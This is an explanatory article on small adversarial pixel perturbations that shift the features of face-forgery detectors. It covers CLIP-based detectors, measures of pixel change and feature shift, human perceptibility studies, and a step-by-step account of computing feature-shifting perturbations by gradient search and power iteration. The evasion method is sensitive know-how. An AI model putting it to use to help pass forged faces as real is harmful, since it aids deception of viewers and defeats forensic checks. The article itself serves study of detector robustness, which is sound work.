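# Small image perturbations that cause large feature shifts, and what they mean for face-forgery detectors

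## Face-forgery detectors and the features they read

A face-forgery detector is a neural network that scores how likely it is that a generative model made or altered the face in a picture. Even a detector that does very well on ordinary test images can classify an image the opposite way after a change to the pixels that no viewer would notice.

In an early case, *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) tested a portrait of Andrew Walz, a fictional candidate for Congress from Rhode Island. A 17-year-old high-school student had invented Walz and given him a website and a Twitter account, which Twitter verified. The portrait came from StyleGAN2, an image generator that produces realistic pictures of imaginary people. One of the best detectors of the day scored it 87% fake. After Carlini and Farid added a faint pattern of pixel changes, the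 same detector scored it 99% real, although the two versions look the same to a person.

### From pixels to a score

A computer represents a colour picture as a list of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for detectors, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a gray level. The picture is a vector x, or a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A change to the picture, called a perturbation, is a vector δ of the same length, and the changed picture is x + δ.

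The detector processes x in two stages. First, the encoder, which is by far the larger part, turns the 150,528 pixel values into a much shorter vector z = φ(x), whose entries are the features. A typical detector today has 1,024 features. A single feature may not represent anything a person could name. The position of the whole vector is what matters, because the encoder tends to place pictures it treats as alike close together. The head then turns the features into a score. In its simplest form, which is very common, it computes a weighted sum, s = w · z + b, where w holds one learned weight per feature and b is a constant, and converts s into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probability reaches a threshold τ, the detector labels the picture "fake".

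The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. Carlini and Farid report results at a threshold that flags 5% of real images as fake. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) instead chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on images held back from training.

The head scores a picture using only the encoder's 1,024 output numbers, roughly one for every 147 pixel values. Pictures with identical features therefore get identical scores however different they look, and the head can give opposite scores to two pictures that look the same if the encoder gives them very different features.

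A network is built from differentiable operations, so one can compute how fast the score changes as each pixel value increases. Together, these 150,528 rates are the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Training uses the same calculus to compute how the error on a fixed set of images changes with the network's parameters (its learned numbers), then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Someone who wants a different verdict on an image can leave the parameters unchanged and use the gradient to choose small changes to the pixels.

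### Kinds of face forgery

Researchers usually sort face forgeries into four families, which Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) define briefly in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. Face swapping replaces one person's identity with another's. Re-enactment transfers one person's movements or expressions to another. Face editing alters attributes such as age or gender, to which *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026) adds hairstyle, skin tone and virtual eyeglasses. Entire-face synthesis generates the face of a person who never existed, such as Andrew Walz.

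These families leave different traces. A swapped face sits inside an otherwise genuine frame, so a detector can look for the seam between them. A synthesised portrait has no such seam because the generator produced every pixel. *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "face forgery" only for local manipulation, whereas DF40, a benchmark of forty forgery techniques, also includes whole-image synthesis. A detector's published accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which families its test set contained.

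### How engineers build detectors today

For years, the standard detector was a convolutional network trained end to end. Such a network has many layers of small filters that slide across the picture, each responding to a local pattern. "End to end" means that the encoder and the head learn together from pictures labelled real or fake. The detector in the Walz case was one of these networks. Its makers trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. It then recognised images from ten generators absent from its training data.

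Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found a limit to that success in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), the dominant type of image generator at the time. The same ResNet-50 design caught about 60% of the fakes from two other GANs, but only 3% to 5% of those from three newer generators that were not GANs, including the first DALL-E. It still classified 99% of real photographs as real. Ojha and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to detect the traces that GANs leave in images and to classify everything else as real.

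To fix this, they used an encoder that had never been trained to separate real images from fake ones. They took CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match 400 million images with their captions, froze its image encoder, and trained only a linear head on the features. On images from newer types of generators, accuracy was 23 percentage points higher than with the ResNet-50 detector. The scale of CLIP's training seems to matter, since an encoder trained on ImageNet, a far smaller collection of labelled photographs, did not work.

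A fully frozen encoder is poor at detecting face forgeries. CLIP learned from captions, which describe who or what is in a picture. When Wang and colleagues analysed CLIP's features on five forgery datasets, 32 of the 1,024 directions accounted for more than 75% of the variation. They think these directions mostly encode identity and background, but their evidence is a set of attention heat maps, which is suggestive at best. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Shortcut Learning* that untuned CLIP reached only 53% to 67% accuracy on three common face datasets. Most current detectors therefore adjust the encoder slightly.

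Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, built one called GenD, which is about as simple as a current detector gets. It handles a picture as follows:

1. A separate program finds the largest face, aligns it, widens the frame around it by a factor of 1.3 and resizes the crop to 224 × 224 pixels.
2. CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer, cuts the crop into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, passes information between the 256 patches through a stack of layers, and outputs a summary vector of 1,024 features.
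3. GenD rescales this vector to length 1, so that every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere.
4. A linear head computes one score for "fake" and one for "real" and converts the pair into probabilities. For a video, GenD averages the probabilities over 32 frames.

Training changes only the head's 2,050 parameters and those of the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the values passed between layers. Together these make up about 0.03% of the model's roughly 304 million parameters. The rest of the encoder stays as OpenAI released it. The training loss combines the usual penalty for wrong answers with a term that pulls features of the same class together (the average of ‖z₁ − z₂‖² over pairs from one class) and a term that spreads all the features out over the sphere. The training data are FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of 720 real videos and four forged versions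 of each. Variants of GenD replace CLIP with other public encoders, Meta's Perception Encoder and DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). The DINO models learn from images without captions or labels.

Tuning so little of the encoder improves detection of forgeries the detector has not seen. Yermakov and colleagues trained several versions on FaceForensics++ and averaged their AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) over 13 other datasets. A frozen CLIP with a linear head scored 0.761, tuning every parameter gave 0.579, and GenD scored 0.921. Two other methods of light tuning scored within 0.01 of GenD, so the choice of which parameters to tune seems to matter much less than tuning some and leaving nearly all of the encoder unchanged.

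Other comparisons also favor CLIP-based detectors, though less clearly. *Spatiotemporal Message Flow Adapter for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for detectors trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on five unseen datasets. Four convolutional detectors from 2022 to 2024 have average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.81, and the CLIP-based ones between 0.84 and 0.93. Part of the gap may come from the re-testing. SBI, one of the convolutional detectors, scored 0.93 on the Celeb-DF-v2 dataset in its original paper but 0.79 in the re-run. Another, LAA-Net, reported 0.954 on that dataset, level with the best CLIP-based systems.

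Still, detectors have shifted toward large pretrained encoders. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on detecting face swaps and re-enactments in degraded images, in which the five leading teams all relied on encoders from the CLIP and DINO families. The winner lightly tuned DINOv3, and the fourth-placed team combined a lightly tuned DINOv2 with a frozen CLIP. The runner-up tuned every parameter of its largest encoders, so full tuning does not always cause the collapse that Yermakov and colleagues saw. They had trained on a single small dataset, while the competitors could use many. *DBCF* (2026), by contrast, combines a frozen CLIP with a frozen DINOv3. As a result of this shift, detectors from unrelated teams now contain the same few public encoders, nearly unchanged, which matters to anyone attacking a detector they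 cannot inspect.

### Access and measures

How easily an attacker can compute a harmful perturbation depends on what they know about the detector. An attacker with white-box access has the whole detector, including its parameters, and can compute its gradient exactly. GenD's code and trained parameters are public, so everyone has white-box access to it. An attacker with black-box access has neither the parameters nor the gradients. Studies differ on whether a black-box attacker may submit pictures and see the scores. Mamede and colleagues don't allow this while the attacker is computing the perturbation.

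AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two measures of harm that recur in the literature. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more fake than a randomly chosen real image. It needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. It can fall below 0.5, and a value near 0 means the detector ranks almost every fake as more genuine than almost every real image.

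The attack success rate depends on the threshold. It is the share of forgeries the detector originally caught that pass as real once perturbed. Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 forgeries, and 600 of those 800 pass as real after perturbation. The attack success rate is 75%, although the detector now misses 800 of the 1,000. Excluding the 200 it had already missed separates the effect of the perturbation from the detector's ordinary errors, but it also means that a poor detector and a good one can have the same attack success rate.

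### Three failures that are easy to confuse

**New kinds of forgery.** A detector may never have learned the traces that a recent generator leaves. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent video generators, and ran existing detectors on them. The CLIP version of GenD fell from an AUC of 0.852 on an earlier benchmark to 0.542 on these clips. Old training data caused much of the poor performance. When they retrained the Perception Encoder version on clips from one of the new generators, it reached an AUC of at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators in the set. But training on clips from a different generator made the average slightly worse than before.

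**Ordinary image damage.** Phones and websites compress, shrink and blur pictures, which removes faint forensic traces first. In *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection*, Cunha, Sotomaior and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on clean and degraded copies of the same images. The score of Xception, a convolutional network trained end to end, fell from 0.884 to 0.609, while that of a frozen DINOv3 with a linear head fell from 0.809 to 0.726. An earlier Xception trained on the same dataset scored 0.708 on degraded images, so training details explain some of Xception's fall. Hopf and colleagues point out that a forger may degrade a picture on purpose. Even then, the blur isn't tailored to a particular detector.

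An attacker can use the gradient of a detector, or of a stand-in model, to find pixel changes that move the detector's output. The following sections focus on this failure. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors and attacked each with two white-box methods that changed each pixel value by at most 8 gray levels. The average attack success rates were 99.78% and 99.96%.

A detector that withstands ordinary image damage can still fail on perturbations designed to evade it. The detector in the Walz case had an AUC of 0.97 on its test images, and its AUC stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring. When Carlini and Farid changed pixel values by at most one gray level, in a pattern computed from the detector itself, the AUC fell to 0.0005.

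The failures can also occur together. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025), a detector listed as UFD classified 48.75% of images correctly before any attack, about the same as guessing, and none afterwards. A detector can also score below chance without being attacked. Shykula and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.136 for Effort, another CLIP-based detector, on unperturbed clips from one commercial video generator. Distinguishing the failures requires testing the same forgeries with and without the perturbation, and this comparison is missing from many detector papers. Yermakov and colleagues tested GenD on 14 unseen datasets and under blur, compression and resizing, but they list targeted attacks among the things they did not evaluate.

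## What counts as a small change and what counts as a large shift

Carlini and Farid changed each pixel value by at most one gray level, while Mamede and colleagues allowed changes of up to eight. Researchers tend to call both changes imperceptible, although the second can have 64 times the energy of the first. To show that a tiny change to the pixels causes a large shift in the features, researchers have to measure the two separately and compare each measurement with a reference scale.

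### Measuring the change to the pixels

Most attack studies limit the largest change to any single pixel value, called the maximum-change norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The limit is the budget, ε. Papers usually write it as a fraction of 255 because networks work with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual budget, 8/255, lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 gray levels. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for all five of its attacks that take a budget.

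The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), combines the changes over the whole picture. If all n values change by the full budget ε, the norm equals ε√n. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 and √n ≈ 388, so a budget of 8/255 allows a norm of at most 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2. For comparison, a uniformly mid-gray picture, with every value at 0.5, has a norm of 194.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels. If r is the root-mean-square change in gray levels, then PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/r). A higher PSNR means a closer match. Since r cannot exceed the budget, a budget of 8/255, or 8 gray levels, guarantees a PSNR of at least 20 log₁₀(255/8) ≈ 30.1 dB. A root-mean-square change of one gray level gives 48.1 dB.

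| Largest change per value (gray levels) | Euclidean length, at most | PSNR, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 48.1 dB |
| 2 | 3.0 | 42.1 dB |
| 4 | 6.1 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 12.2 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 | 24.3 | 24.0 dB |

The two norms can give very different measures of the same change. Suppose someone turns a 7 × 7 square of pixels from black to white, which any viewer would notice, and leaves the rest of the picture alone. The maximum change is 255 gray levels, the largest possible. But the Euclidean length is 12.1 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB, almost exactly the same as if every pixel had changed by 8 gray levels.

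The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, give the standard formula for a pair of patches x and y as a product of three factors, which compare brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) × (σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here μ is a patch's average value, σ is its standard deviation and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. The constants C prevent division by numbers close to zero. The score for the whole picture is the average of the scores for the 11 × 11 windows centred on each pixel. Identical pictures score 1.

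Unlike the norms, SSIM depends on where a change falls. With the usual constants, noise that has a standard deviation of 8 gray levels and is uncorrelated with the image lowers SSIM to about 0.51 on a smooth cheek, where the original pixel values have a standard deviation of 2. On hair, where the original values have a standard deviation of 40, the same noise lowers SSIM only to 0.98.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network to compare the pictures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) passes both pictures through an image classifier and records the outputs of its layers. At each position in a layer, it rescales the outputs to length 1, then divides them by the square root of the number of positions in that layer. It joins the results into one long vector per picture, and LPIPS is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.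 The original version of LPIPS also has weights learned from human judgements. Across seven kinds of attack, LPIPS based on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the perturbation. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than the Euclidean norm.

However, LPIPS is itself a distance between features, so small perturbations can shift it a lot too. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes perturbations of at most 0.05, or about 13 gray levels, that make LPIPS large. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can reverse which of two pictures a metric ranks as closer to a third. A low LPIPS also doesn't guarantee that a change is hard to see. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, viewers noticed one of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks 9% of the time and the other 27%.

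### Whether people can see it

Rozsa and colleagues observed that the early papers on adversarial perturbations required them to be imperceptible but never defined the word. Researchers instead relied on a budget, which limits the size of the change. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) points out that standard benchmarks assume a change within 8/255 never alters what a person recognises in a picture. Against one unusually robust classifier, perturbations within that budget "not infrequently" altered human perception in much the same way as they altered the classifier's output.

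A few teams have tested whether people notice perturbations. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each picture for one second, with a quarter-second blank between the original and the perturbed version, and asked whether the two were the same. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, used examples to teach 330 people what a perturbation looks like, then showed them photographs of birds one at a time. In the test on faces, from *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), 26 volunteers saw the original and the perturbed portrait side by side and had to pick the perturbed one or answer that the two were the same. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that answer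 questions about pictures, participants sorted 50 images, half of them perturbed, into "perturbed" and "clean".

| Share of perturbed pictures noticed | 2 gray levels | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues (shown in turn) | 7% | 11% | 39% | – |
| Redgrave and Czajka (shown singly) | mostly missed | over half | over 80% | – |
| Xu and colleagues (faces, side by side) | – | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
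| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* (sorted) | – | – | 27.4% | 42% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and people sometimes report differences that aren't there. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so 7% at 2 gray levels is only slightly above the false-alarm rate. Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance because there were three possible answers. But a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero, so some of that 35% may be real detections.

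The pattern of a perturbation matters as well as its size. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier*, participants chose the 20 most perturbed-looking of 40 images, all with a perturbation budget of 16 gray levels. They picked 84% of the images from one attack method and about 30% of those from another. The target model may matter too. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on a robust network, and Laidlaw and colleagues computed their perturbations on classifiers hardened against attack.

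On this evidence, people who are looking for a change of 8/255 can often see it, including on faces. A change of one or two gray levels is much more likely to be invisible. Carlini and Farid's result at one gray level therefore doesn't depend on the usual assumption that people can't see a change of eight. Mamede and colleagues measured near-perfect attack success rates at eight gray levels, and calling those changes invisible does depend on that assumption. None of the four tests used pictures perturbed against a forgery detector, so it is still an assumption that such changes are invisible at 8/255.

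A perturbation is harder to notice when someone is scrolling past a profile picture, with no original to compare it with and no warning. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) tested viewers in conditions closer to these. Forty people watched a shuffled mix of genuine, perturbed and forged videos and judged whether each looked suspicious or fake. They flagged 0.8% of the clean genuine videos and 3.26% of the perturbed genuine ones. The rate for perturbed videos is about four times as high but still low, though the method favours textured regions, where noise is harder to see.

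### Smooth skin, small shifts and new lighting

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) found in *Perception matters* that even small perturbations can visibly damage a fake portrait, because facial and background regions are often smooth. Perturbations within the same size limit can therefore go unnoticed in a photograph of gravel but be easy to see on a cheek.

Conversely, changes that hardly anyone would notice or mind often have a large norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) explains that slightly rotating or shifting a picture is almost indistinguishable to people but produces a large norm. If dark hair at gray level 40 meets bright skin at 200, moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along that edge by 160. Brightening a whole picture by 20 gray levels gives a PSNR of only 22.1 dB, far lower than the 8/255 budget allows,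 but the picture just looks a little lighter.

SSIM stays high after the brightening (about 0.99 for a patch of medium brightness) but drops after the shift, because it compares patches at the same position. Rozsa and colleagues therefore align the two pictures before computing it. For one photograph of a goldfish, the aligned score was 0.341 for a perturbation that changed pixels by at most 21 gray levels, and 0.986 for another that changed them by at most 25. The second perturbation had the larger maximum change but a far smaller Euclidean norm.

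Relighting is harder to classify as small or large. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect portraits against face-swapping software by changing the apparent lighting and adding noise of at most 0.02, or about 5 gray levels. The method allows a large maximum change as long as the face looks natural. When 72 people rated the visible artefacts from 1 to 5, the relit portraits received a 4 or 5 in 34.5% of ratings, compared with 7.4% for untouched photographs. Two older methods, run with noise of up to 0.05, received 61.1% and 74.1%. Given the result for untouched photographs, the paper's conclusion that relighting has minimal impact on image quality seems generous. The test also can't show whether people objected to the lighting or the noise.

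Face-enhancement filters can improve a portrait's appearance and also help it evade a detector, according to *Realism to Deception* (2025). A viewer may find a retouched or relit face ordinary but still see at once that it differs from the original. Such edits can be a serious problem for detectors, but they are not evidence that an unnoticeable change shifts their features.

### Measuring the shift in the features

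The feature shift is Δz = z′ − z, where z = φ(x) and z′ = φ(x + δ). The most direct measure of its size is its Euclidean length, ‖Δz‖₂. The main alternative is cosine distance, 1 − (z · z′)/(‖z‖‖z′‖), which depends only on the angle between the old and new feature vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. In GenD, every feature vector has length 1, so the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance and the choice between them hardly matters. In an encoder that doesn't normalize its feature vectors, a perturbation could double every feature and leave the cosine distance at 0.

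A raw Euclidean distance doesn't show on its own whether a shift is large, because its units are arbitrary. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 would make all feature distances ten times larger without changing any scores. Cosine distance doesn't change under that rescaling, but it still has to be compared with the typical distance between unrelated faces. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between a face and its perturbed copy is a large shift if unrelated faces typically have a similarity of 0.9, but a modest one if they average 0.1.

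One way to judge a feature shift is to divide it by the shift caused by random noise of equal size. The ratio shows how much of the effect comes from the perturbation's pattern and how much from adding any disturbance at all. The noise must match the perturbation in the right norm. Noise drawn uniformly between −8 and +8 gray levels has the same maximum change as a perturbation that moves every value by exactly 8, but its Euclidean length is 42% shorter, which inflates the ratio. Randomly choosing +8 or −8 at each value matches both norms. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, found that features changed about 100 times faster along optimised directions than along random ones. Even with a ratio that high, the shift can be small if random noise barely changes the features.

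The distance between unrelated images gives a better sense of scale and is easy to estimate. If μ is the average feature vector of a collection and V is the average of ‖z − μ‖², then the average squared distance between two images drawn independently from the collection is 2V. The ratio ‖Δz‖₂/√(2V) therefore compares the shift with a typical distance between unrelated images. A ratio near 1 means that the perturbed image is about as far from its original as an unrelated image would be. For a face-forgery detector, the collection should consist of aligned face crops. Two faces are probably much closer together in the features than a face and a lorry, so using general photographs would make the shift look too small.

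The third yardstick is the gap between average real and average fake features, g = μ_real − μ_fake. The quantity t = (Δz · g)/‖g‖₂² measures how far a shift moves a fake along the line towards the real average. At t = 1 the shift covers the whole gap, and at t = 0 it makes no progress along that line. For example, if unrelated faces are typically 1.0 apart and the gap is 0.4, a perturbation that moves a fake by 0.5 covers only half the typical distance between unrelated faces. If that shift points along g, t is 1.25, which is more than the whole gap, but in another direction t could be zero. Whether the detector's verdict changes also depends on the head.

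Published measurements often lack one or more of these comparisons. Krakover and colleagues show that the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for clean and perturbed images falls even at small budgets, although they computed the perturbations on other classifiers. They also show that the average features of clean and perturbed images move apart as the budget grows. The distance between these averages can understate the individual shifts, because shifts in different directions partly cancel. Xu and colleagues compared the five main directions of variation inside an image generator for clean and perturbed faces, and found a cosine similarity of 0.30 at a budget of 4 gray levels. They give no matching figure for two sets of clean faces, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the perturbation caused.

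The strongest demonstration comes from Salman and colleagues, who changed pictures imperceptibly until their features nearly matched those of a chosen, unrelated picture. A classifier using the same features then labelled altered photographs of cats as a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The features had moved almost the full distance between two unrelated pictures, which is a large shift whatever the units. These were general photographs and a general-purpose encoder, so the result doesn't settle how far a face detector's features move.

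### Generator latents and matching features

Researchers use "latent space" for both a detector's features and a generative model's inputs. A generator latent is an input v from which a generative model G makes an image, x = G(v). *Realism to Deception* mentions earlier work that evaded detectors by altering the generator latent instead of the pixels of the finished image.

A small step in v does not guarantee a small pixel change G(v + Δv) − G(v). It may alter the person's expression, hair or identity. Image editors rely on this kind of control. Xu and colleagues, for example, describe directions in a diffusion model's internal features that change facial appearance. If the detector's features then shift, the visible change may be the reason, and an encoder that responds to a new hairstyle is working normally. Like any other picture, an edited one counts here only if its pixel change is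 too small to see and its feature shift is large by a stated yardstick.

Conversely, pictures that look different can have nearly identical features. Some of this is unavoidable when an encoder compresses 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 features. Small changes to a given picture have a roughly linear effect on its features, so at least 149,504 independent directions of pixel change leave all the features almost unchanged.

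Salman and colleagues perturbed pictures of a church, a cauliflower and a strawberry, among others, until their features nearly matched those of a photograph of a boy holding a fish. The perturbed church still looks like the original picture and nothing like the photograph of the boy, but its features are very different from the original's and almost the same as the photograph's.

A forgery detector should ideally treat two genuine portraits alike even if the people, clothes and lighting differ, so matching features are not always a fault. They are a problem when a real face and a forged one share them.

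## How a feature-shifting perturbation is computed

Gradients show which small pixel changes will push the features in a chosen direction, and repeating those changes is usually enough to produce a perturbation like the one in Salman and colleagues' church picture. Trial and error would not work, because there are 150,528 pixel values to choose. The method requires white-box access to the encoder but not to the head. Researchers developed it on general image encoders, not on forgery detectors.

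### Two goals

One goal is to move the features as far as possible from where they started:

maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The other is to bring them to the features of a chosen target picture xₜ:

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(xₜ)‖₂² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Some researchers use cosine distance instead of squared Euclidean distance. For the second goal, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) requires the distance to the target's features to fall below a small constant η.

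The usual attack aims at the output label instead:

maximise ℓ(h(φ(x + δ)), y) over the same δ

Here h is the head, y is the correct label and ℓ is the training loss, which penalizes wrong answers. This attack requires the head and a label, and it succeeds as soon as the features cross the head's dividing line, however much they still resemble the original. An attack on the features needs neither a head nor a label, so one perturbation can affect every system built on the same encoder. It also takes less computation because it runs only the encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports that the encoder has only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in four models that answer questions about pictures. However, a large shift may lie in a direction that the head ignores, which would leave the head's output unchanged.

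### One step of the search

The same loop serves both goals:

1. Run the current picture x + δ through the encoder and compute the difference r that the search should act on. For matching, r = φ(xₜ) − φ(x + δ), the gap still to close. For moving away, r = φ(x + δ) − φ(x), the shift so far, which the search tries to lengthen.
2. Pass r backwards through the encoder to get Jᵀr, which has one entry per pixel value. J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value, whose entries say how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. An entry of Jᵀr is large and positive if raising that pixel value would move the features along r.
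3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction of Jᵀr. Many methods use only the signs, so every value goes up or down by the same small amount.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from the new picture, where the Jacobian is slightly different.

The encoder that Salman and colleagues studied has a Jacobian of 1,024 × 150,528, or about 154 million entries. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives Jᵀr without writing out J. For some layers, J is too large to write out. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, estimate that the matrix for one early layer and a batch of 64 pictures would take up about 30 terabytes.

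*The Odds are Odd* (2019) explains why the step works. A pixel change of ηJᵀr, where η is a small step size, moves the features by about ηJJᵀr. The component of that movement along r is proportional to rᵀJJᵀr = ‖Jᵀr‖². Unless Jᵀr is zero, this is positive, so a small enough step brings the features closer to the target. Roboticists use the same method, called the Jacobian transpose method, to find joint angles that bring a robot's hand to a given point. Inverting J instead would give the whole pixel change at once, but that approach is prone to instability.

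### Why moving away needs a random start

When the goal is to match another picture's features, the search can start at the original picture, because r is the difference between two different pictures' features. When the goal is to move away from the original features, r = φ(x) − φ(x) = 0 at the original picture, so Jᵀr is zero for any encoder and the search cannot move from there. The distance from the original features is at its minimum at that point, so its gradient is zero even if the distance rises steeply nearby.

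Cosine distance has the same problem, as *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) shows for features of recorded speech. The remedy is to start from a tiny random perturbation. Zini and colleagues add noise with a scale of about 0.0003 gray levels, which is far too weak to matter in itself but makes r nonzero. *PA-Attack* (2026) avoids the problem by moving the features towards a dissimilar "prototype" instead of merely away from the original, which gives the search a definite direction.

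### The leading singular direction

For small perturbations, the feature shift is approximately Jδ. Linear algebra provides a set of pixel patterns v₁, v₂, … of length 1, all at right angles to one another, whose effects on the features are also at right angles. These are the singular directions of J. Pattern vᵢ shifts the features by a distance σᵢ, its singular value, and by convention σ₁ is the largest. If δ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, then

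‖Jδ‖₂² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + … ≤ σ₁²‖δ‖₂²

The two sides are equal when δ lies entirely along v₁, the leading singular direction. So if the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited, the largest feature shift, to first order, comes from using the full allowed norm along v₁ or −v₁.

The search for the farthest features finds v₁ without computing the singular directions. Since r ≈ Jδ, each step moves the pixels along JᵀJδ. Multiplying δ by JᵀJ scales each coefficient cᵢ by σᵢ², so the share of v₁ grows with each step. When the vector is rescaled to a fixed length each time, this procedure is called power iteration. It works from almost any random start, because a random pattern nearly always contains some of v₁.

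*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a network's output probabilities to train the network to be smoother. Its approximation takes at most two forward and two backward passes. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses power iteration to find the distortions that a model of vision predicts people will notice most and least.

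The perturbation budget is usually a cap, ε, on how much each pixel value can change, and this affects which perturbation is best. The leading singular direction may put most of its change in a few pixels and leave the others well below the cap. Under the cap, some best first-order perturbation always changes every value by the full ε, so the problem is to choose which values to raise and which to lower. Khrulkov and Oseledets handle this case with a more general form of power iteration, which they credit to Boyd.

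### An example with four pixels and two features

Suppose a picture has four pixels and an encoder computes two features from them:

z₁ = 3(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)
z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

The encoder is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every picture. Its rows are (3, 3, −3, −3) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The leading singular direction is (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, with σ₁ = 6, and the next is (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, with σ₂ = 2. Brightening all four pixels equally changes neither feature.

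Let the picture be x = (120, 110, 100, 90), which has features (120, 20), and let the budget be 2 gray levels. To move the features away, start with δ = (1, 0, 0, 0), which stands in for a random start. The shift is r = (3, 1), and

Jᵀr = 3 × (3, 3, −3, −3) + 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1) = (10, 8, −8, −10)

The signs are +, +, −, −, so a step of one gray level changes the perturbation to (2, 1, −1, −1). The next step has the same signs and gives (3, 2, −2, −2), which is clipped to (2, 2, −2, −2) to stay within the budget.

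| | Perturbation | Feature shift | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 1) | 3.2 |
| After step 1 | (2, 1, −1, −1) | (15, 1) | 15.0 |
| After step 2 | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (24, 0) | 24.0 |

Further steps don't change the perturbation, which now lies along the leading singular direction and has a Euclidean norm of 4, so the shift is 6 × 4 = 24. The pattern (2, −2, 2, −2) is just as large but shifts the features by only 8, and adding 2 to every pixel doesn't shift them at all.

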